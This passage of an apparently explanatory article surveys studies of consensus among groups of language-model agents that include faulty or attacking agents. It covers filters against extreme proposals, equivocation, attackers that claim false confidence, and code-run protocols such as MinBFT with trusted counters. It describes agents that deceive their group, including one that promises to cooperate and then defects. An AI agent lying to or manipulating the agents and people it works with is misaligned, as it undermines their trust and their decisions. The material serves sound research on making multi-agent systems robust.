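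The faulty agents tried to split the group by proposing very low or very high numbers. Anand and Pappas also tested a filter from classical algorithms, in which ordinary code removes the f lowest and f highest numbers and passes the rest to the model. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed at three settings of the model's randomness.

| Randomness setting | No faulty agents | Two faulty, no filter | Two faulty, filter | Four faulty, no filter | Four faulty, filter |
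|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Each percentage comes from only ten games, so small differences mean little, but the effect of the filter is clear. Giving the agents more time did not have the same effect. With six faulty agents and no filter, the group never agreed, whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

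Suppose five honest agents propose 18, 20, 21, 23 and 25, and two faulty ones propose 1 and 49. Code filters out the two lowest and two highest numbers, so every honest agent's model receives only 20, 21 and 23.

Equivocation would make this harder. The two faulty agents could both send 1 to Alice's agent and 49 to Bob's. Alice's agent would keep 18, 20 and 21, while Bob's would keep 21, 23 and 25. Both agents would still discard the extreme numbers, but they would be choosing from different lists and might need several more rounds to converge. A trusted counter would prevent the conflicting proposals. A faulty agent could still send its number to Alice's agent and nothing to Bob's, so the agents would also have to forward what they received.

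Anand and Pappas did not test this attack, because each of their agents broadcast a single number per round. The classical limit allows for equivocation, so their honest agents failed at an easier problem than the one the limit describes.

Their filter also helped a group with no faulty agents. When it always removed the six lowest and six highest numbers, the group agreed in every game, compared with 60% without the filter. Part of the benefit therefore comes from giving the models fewer numbers to choose from. Anand and Pappas warn that a cleverer attacker could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range. In a network where not every agent could hear every other, the filter helped little, because the honest agents already agreed in most games with up to four faulty agents, the limit that theory guarantees for that network.

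### The same wrong answer for everyone

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question, because its definition of a faulty agent includes one that sends inconsistent information to different neighbours. But its experiments did not test that behaviour. In all of them, the attackers sent their neighbours a weak model's answers to unrelated questions and claimed complete confidence in them.

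The agents answered questions with known correct answers, mostly in mathematics. In Lee and colleagues' protocol, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. It discards up to a fixed number of those that score below its own, then uses the rest to revise its answer. Since each agent judges only the answers it receives, the method might also limit the harm from conflicting answers, but this has not been tested.

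Lee and colleagues compared this with an earlier method that gives more weight to agents that report more confidence. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that the earlier method worked with six faulty agents out of seven, far beyond the classical limit of one-third. But their faulty agents were weaker models that made mistakes, not attackers that lied about their confidence, and the study used only ten selected questions per task. When Lee and colleagues put one attacker in a fully connected group of seven, the method reduced average accuracy on a mathematics competition from 61.9% to zero.

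Lee and colleagues also tested four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, with three attackers. Before communicating, the four agents answered every question in another mathematics competition correctly. After six rounds, most of them were right on 93.3% of questions with the new protocol and on 10% with the confidence-based one. Talking to the attackers made the agents less accurate under either protocol, and a trusted counter would not have helped, because the attackers never contradicted themselves.

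An agent can also mislead a group about what it will do by sending everyone the same false message. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four agents each announced one word and then chose whether to cooperate. The agents all earned the highest reward only if all four cooperated. One faulty agent always told everyone it would cooperate and then defected, so the group could never earn that reward. Cooperation among the other three agents fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second.

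El Mir and colleagues also ran games without a faulty agent in which each agent saw only two neighbours' messages. When the instructions mentioned this restriction, all four agents cooperated in 5% of rounds. When the instructions mentioned neither the restriction nor the number of players, all four cooperated in every round. Like the effect of the warning in Berdoz and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that agents coordinate less well when they have reason to suspect that something is hidden. Non-equivocation might therefore help indirectly if the instructions could truthfully say that nobody can receive a conflicting message, but none of these studies tried that.

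### Stronger models agree more often

The low success rates for small Qwen and Llama models do not apply to language models in general. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), 50 agents chose between two arbitrary opinions while seeing everyone's current choice. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while the weaker Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. De Marzo et al. estimated that groups of Llama 3 70B stop agreeing reliably beyond about 30 agents, and groups of GPT-4 Turbo beyond about 1,000.

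In *AgentsNet* (2025), Grötschla, Müller and colleagues tested groups of 4 to 16 agents that could talk only to their neighbours and had to choose the same value, 0 or 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, GPT-4.1 mini 99% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Haiku 69% of the time. Choosing between two values is easier than choosing among 51, so the models alone don't explain why these results differ from those of Berdoz and colleagues.

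In a harder test, *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) gave agents competing interests. It put 36 agents in a network and asked them to agree on red or blue. Each agent earned £0.20 if the group chose its preferred colour, £0.15 if the group chose the other, and nothing if the group didn't agree unanimously. None of the agents was faulty. GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games. In the same six set-ups, six older open-weight models together reached agreement in only 2 of 1,080 games.

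GPT-5.6 Sol still failed in one kind of network, which had nine tightly connected clusters of four agents with few links between them. The agents never reached agreement there without messages, and reached it in 18 of 30 games when neighbours could talk. If each agent follows the majority of its neighbours, one cluster can settle on red and the next on blue. Nearly every agent then sees a local majority for its own colour, so the group gets stuck even though every agent reports its choice honestly.

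Jones and colleagues found that games with more private messages were less likely to end in agreement. When Mistral Large could message single agents as well as the whole group, its successes fell from 28 games out of 30 to 13. An agent could use private messages to tell its neighbours different things, but the study did not measure whether any did. The extra option may instead have confused the model or drawn information away from the public channel.

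In these three studies, the stronger models' high success rates all come from groups without faulty agents. These results show that more capable models stall much less, at least when the choice is simple, but they don't show how such models would cope with a member that equivocates.

### Leaving the protocol to ordinary code

Ordinary software can run the protocol for a group of agents by collecting the votes, counting them and deciding when to stop, while each model supplies only the proposal or judgement that the software needs. A model can also help write that software. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes coding agents that use GPT-6.1 Sol to search for new consensus protocols, which ordinary machines can then run.

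In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), some models write answers and others score them. Code signs the messages and uses a reliable broadcast protocol, so a faulty agent cannot give different answers or scores to different evaluators. The code then combines the scores into the point with the smallest total distance from all of them, which limits the effect of a few extreme scores. If two answers tie, a fixed rule based on their hashes picks one, so the evaluators don't have to negotiate.

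This design has an explicit defence against equivocation, but Jo and Park tested the system only against bad answers and biased scores. With eight honest evaluators, it chose a correct answer until the seventh faulty evaluator joined. In the same example, the evaluators ranked one wrong answer above a correct one. Code can make all the agents accept the same ranking, but the quality of that ranking depends on the models' judgement.

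In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) prove what such a division can guarantee. A programmer describes the whole exchange of messages once, and their software turns the description into a separate program for each agent. The description treats calls to a language model as steps with unpredictable results. Suppose a planning agent's model decides whether a plan needs review. The software automatically sends the planner's decision to the agent that collects the results, so that agent doesn't wait for a review that will never come.

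Bollig and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that the agents can never deadlock, with all of them waiting for one another, whatever the models write. The proof assumes that every agent runs its generated program, so it does not cover an attacker who replaces that program. It also does not guarantee that the agents will agree, because two models can exchange opinions forever without a deadlock.

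The protocol also needs a precise test of whether two proposals are the same. Code can easily compare numbers, dates or hashes, but two models may express the same answer in different words. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether the agents' answers are equivalent, and another to choose an answer if they are not. If each agent made that judgement with its own model, honest agents could reach different conclusions about whether they had agreed. Having the models choose from a fixed list is safer.

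Once code runs the protocol, the results about replicas apply again, and non-equivocation becomes useful. Suppose three organisations must choose a delivery date over a slow network, and one of them may be faulty. Each organisation's model proposes a date from an agreed list, and the organisation's software signs the proposal. The software then runs MinBFT with a trusted counter at each organisation, and the first proposal in the agreed order becomes the decision. Without the counters, the same guarantee would require a fourth organisation.

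The chosen date could still be one that only the faulty organisation wanted, because MinBFT provides weak agreement. The organisations could require every model to approve the date before it becomes final, but any one model could then block it by refusing or staying silent.
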